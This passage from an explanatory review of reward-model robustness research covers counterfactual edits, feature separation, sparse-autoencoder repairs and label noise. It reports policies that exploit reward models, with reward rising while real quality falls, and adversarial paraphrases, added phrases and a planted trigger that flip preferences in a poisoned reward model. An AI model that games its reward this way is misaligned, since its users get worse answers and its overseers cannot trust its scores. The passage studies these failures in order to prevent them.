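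$$w_i=\max(0.1,\;1-s_i)$$

Suppose A contains bold text, and removing it lowers A's score from 3.0 to 2.5. B scores −1.6, so the gap falls from 4.6 to 4.1. The sensitivity is 0.5, and the pair gets half its normal weight. This result is questionable, because A still scores far above B and the model can learn about "not" from the pair. The formula uses the change in score in points rather than as a fraction of the gap, so it can reduce the weight of useful minimal pairs.

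The average results are still good. Liu and colleagues trained two reward models of different sizes and tested them on RM-Bench, where "Normal" accuracy is measured by comparing answers in the same style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
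| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Normal accuracy rose for both models, so relying less on style did not make them worse at finding errors overall. But many RM-Bench errors are longer than one word, and Skywork-Reward-V2 did far better through its data alone.

Measuring sensitivity only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's Hard accuracy to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. At that stage, the reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to reveal.

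DynaCF makes its edits with fixed rules and then checks them. Token overlap with the original must be at least 55% for ordinary conversation, 75% for code and 85% for maths. Edits to maths and code must also keep every number, because one changed digit can make a correct solution wrong.

These checks measure the share of words an edit keeps, which doesn't reliably show whether it keeps the meaning. B changes A's meaning but keeps eight of its nine words, or 89%, which would pass even the threshold for maths. C preserves the meaning but keeps only four words, or 44%, and would fail even the loosest threshold. Most of the protection comes from the rules, which don't normally delete a "not". But a medical answer falls under the rules for conversation, which allow shortening and don't require numbers to stay, so a shortened answer could lose a dose and still count as unchanged in meaning.

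Liu and colleagues also tried training directly on the edited pairs. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 72.6% with a small weight on these pairs and to 71.8% with a larger one. Edits that accidentally removed useful content may be part of the reason. An imperfect edit does less damage when used as a test than when used for training, because it can reduce a pair's weight but doesn't add a wrong label.

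### Separating features inside the model

Other researchers try to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the internal state into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second scorer learns to predict preferences from the other part, while training removes whatever helps it do so. A decoder must rebuild the original state from both parts together, which stops the model from discarding information. A penalty limits how much information each part can hold.

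The model is trained without labels for which features are relevant, so the name "causal" is questionable. If longer answers usually win, length helps predict preferences, and training would push it out of the supposedly irrelevant part. The decoder still needs that information, so it would end up in the part that determines the score. The split therefore separates features that predict the labels from those that don't, whether or not they make an answer better. The limit on information works against this, but it could also remove information about a "not" that decides only a few training pairs.

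One planted cue reduced CausalRM's accuracy less than that of an ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. In the tests, 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones had this opening. Accuracy was lower than with clean training and test data by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM, and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits information without splitting the state, so the limit may account for much of CausalRM's benefit.

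Resistance to one cue did not reliably predict reward hacking elsewhere. On two maths tests, the policy solved 66.9% of problems before reinforcement learning. It solved 48.0% after training with InfoRM, 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 74.0% with CausalRM. CausalRM's own accuracy also rose in most tests, but fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH, the harder maths set. The main experiments did not include one-word edits that change meaning.

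Semantic alignment regularisation rewards answers that fit the question. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer. The reconstruction error $s$ should be low when the answer addresses the prompt. They add it to the preference loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c-r_r)+k(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

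The $r$ that minimizes this loss is the ordinary reward minus $k\,s$, so answers that fit the prompt poorly score lower. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83% for the larger of two models.

The decoder gave chosen answers a lower error than stylistic rewrites of them in 87.7% of cases, which suggests that it ignores some padding and flattery. But it distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones about half the time, no better than chance. A and B concern the same two drugs, so the prompt should be about equally easy to reconstruct from either. Lu and colleagues also switch the extra term off when the chosen answer's error is too far above the rejected one's, because a safe refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that does what the user asked.

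### Why paraphrases are harder to correct

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. This can make the features easier to separate. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used such features to repair reward models without retraining them.

It first collected edits that reversed a correct preference. GPT-4o reworded both answers at the words the score was most sensitive to, for up to 15 rounds, until the worse answer scored higher. In another attack, a program added a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one. Feature steering then suppressed the 200 features that these edits activated most. Residual correction instead learned a small adjustment to the score, using a training loss that requires a margin on the altered pairs and penalises any adjustment on unaltered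 ones.

The table shows the percentage of reversed preferences that each method restored on Anthropic's dataset about harmless answers. Without a repair, this percentage is 0 by construction.

| Reward model | Paraphrases, steering | Paraphrases, correction | Added phrases, steering | Added phrases, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 29.5% | 20.5% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 44.0% | 33.3% | 60.5% | 95.2% |
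| Beaver-7B | 25.5% | 65.3% | 39.3% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 35.4% | 26.6% | 50.4% | 92.0% |

Correction nearly always restored the preference after an added phrase, but for three of the four models it restored at most a third of preferences after a paraphrase. When trained on paraphrases, it also reversed 2% to 15% of preferences on unaltered pairs. Correction worked better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, where it restored 52% to 82% of preferences after a paraphrase.

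*Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that paraphrasing affects features closely tied to meaning. For example, a feature that reacts to "dangerous" might be active for C but not for A. Suppressing it could bring their scores closer, but would also remove information the model needs to recognise other warnings.

A control experiment supports this explanation. On the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8% of preferences after paraphrases, almost the same as the 35.4% for the selected features. Suppressing the selected features did make a large difference for added phrases and for a trigger word planted in the training data.

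The repairs carried over only partly to new edits. Correction on the Skywork Llama model restored 68.7% with new wordings for the added phrases, compared with 81.3% with the original wordings. It restored 17.8% when Claude wrote the paraphrases, compared with 20.5% when GPT-4o wrote them.

The added phrases may also change a response's meaning. Adding "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to A would tell the user to distrust correct medical advice. A should still score higher than B, but it arguably deserves a lower score than it had without the warning. The experiment requires only that the better answer still score higher, which is a safer standard than requiring its score to stay the same.

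### Who decides which edits matter?

All methods that train on edits need someone, or some program, to decide what each edit does. If that decision is wrong, the reward model learns the error. Suppose B-like reversals appear many times in Crome's training data, with a share $q$ wrongly labelled as ties and the rest correctly labelled as worse. If the model can't tell the mislabelled cases apart, the expected loss is lowest when the original wins with probability $1-q/2$, which corresponds to a reward gap of

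$$\ln\frac{2-q}{q}$$

With 2% of the labels wrong, the gap is 4.6, about right for A and B. It falls to 2.9 with 10% wrong and 1.1 with 50% wrong. A few mistakes are tolerable, but an editor that often misses reversals would train the reward model to miss them too.

Errors of this size are plausible. When Shihab and colleagues reordered maths solutions, 11.3% of the supposedly harmless edits were really harmful. At that rate, $q$ would be about 10% in a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and supposedly harmless edits.

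Language models can also struggle with the word "not" itself. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined cases in which a model repeats its original answer after the prompt is negated. The model did process the negation, but too weakly. In one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), the share of attention on the answer tokens fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had been confident about. A model that labels edits might make similar mistakes on familiar medical claims, although comparing two versions side by side is a different task and may be easier.

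Even perfect labels cover only the kinds of edit in the training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model that was retrained on exploits a policy had discovered. Its average test accuracy stayed about the same. A new policy trained against it first improved on a separate evaluation, MindEval, and then got worse while its reward kept rising. Most of the new policy's exploits differed from the earlier ones.

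Developers can search automatically for cues they have not listed. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer scores higher than another. They tested each proposal by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, the share of proposals that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48% after they trained the language model on test results.

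The tests show which behaviours change the score, but He and colleagues have to judge which of these seem unrelated to quality. They add those behaviours to rejected answers and retrain the reward model to keep preferring the chosen ones. A confident tone is a real flaw where it replaces a necessary hedge, even though it might seem unrelated to quality. If a behaviour appears mostly in rejected answers, the reward model may also overcorrect and penalise it even in good ones.

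Labelling every possible edit correctly resembles building an aligned distance, which Tramèr and colleagues proved to be as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had all the correct labels could use them to compare any two answers. There are also too many edits to label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, A has about 450,000 one-word replacements and 90 billion two-word replacements, most of them nonsense, so the reward model has to generalise from a tiny sample.

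However, training requires labels only for that sample, and a local edit can be much easier to judge than a whole answer. Someone who knows nothing about warfarin can see that A and B contradict each other. If a doctor has already confirmed A, that person can label B as wrong.

Rules can sometimes supply the label too. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* edits image captions and always labels the edited version as worse than the original. Changing one detail, three details or every editable detail (13.6 on average) made less than one percentage point of difference on two benchmarks, although captions with more changes were much easier to tell from the originals in training.

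The shortcut depends on knowing that the original is right. If the original is wrong, adding "not" can improve it. The correct label can also depend on the prompt, since removing bullet points is harmless unless the user asked for a list. Some small edits need an expert to label them. A layperson can see that a warfarin dose has changed from 5 mg to 6 mg, but not whether the new dose is wrong for the patient.
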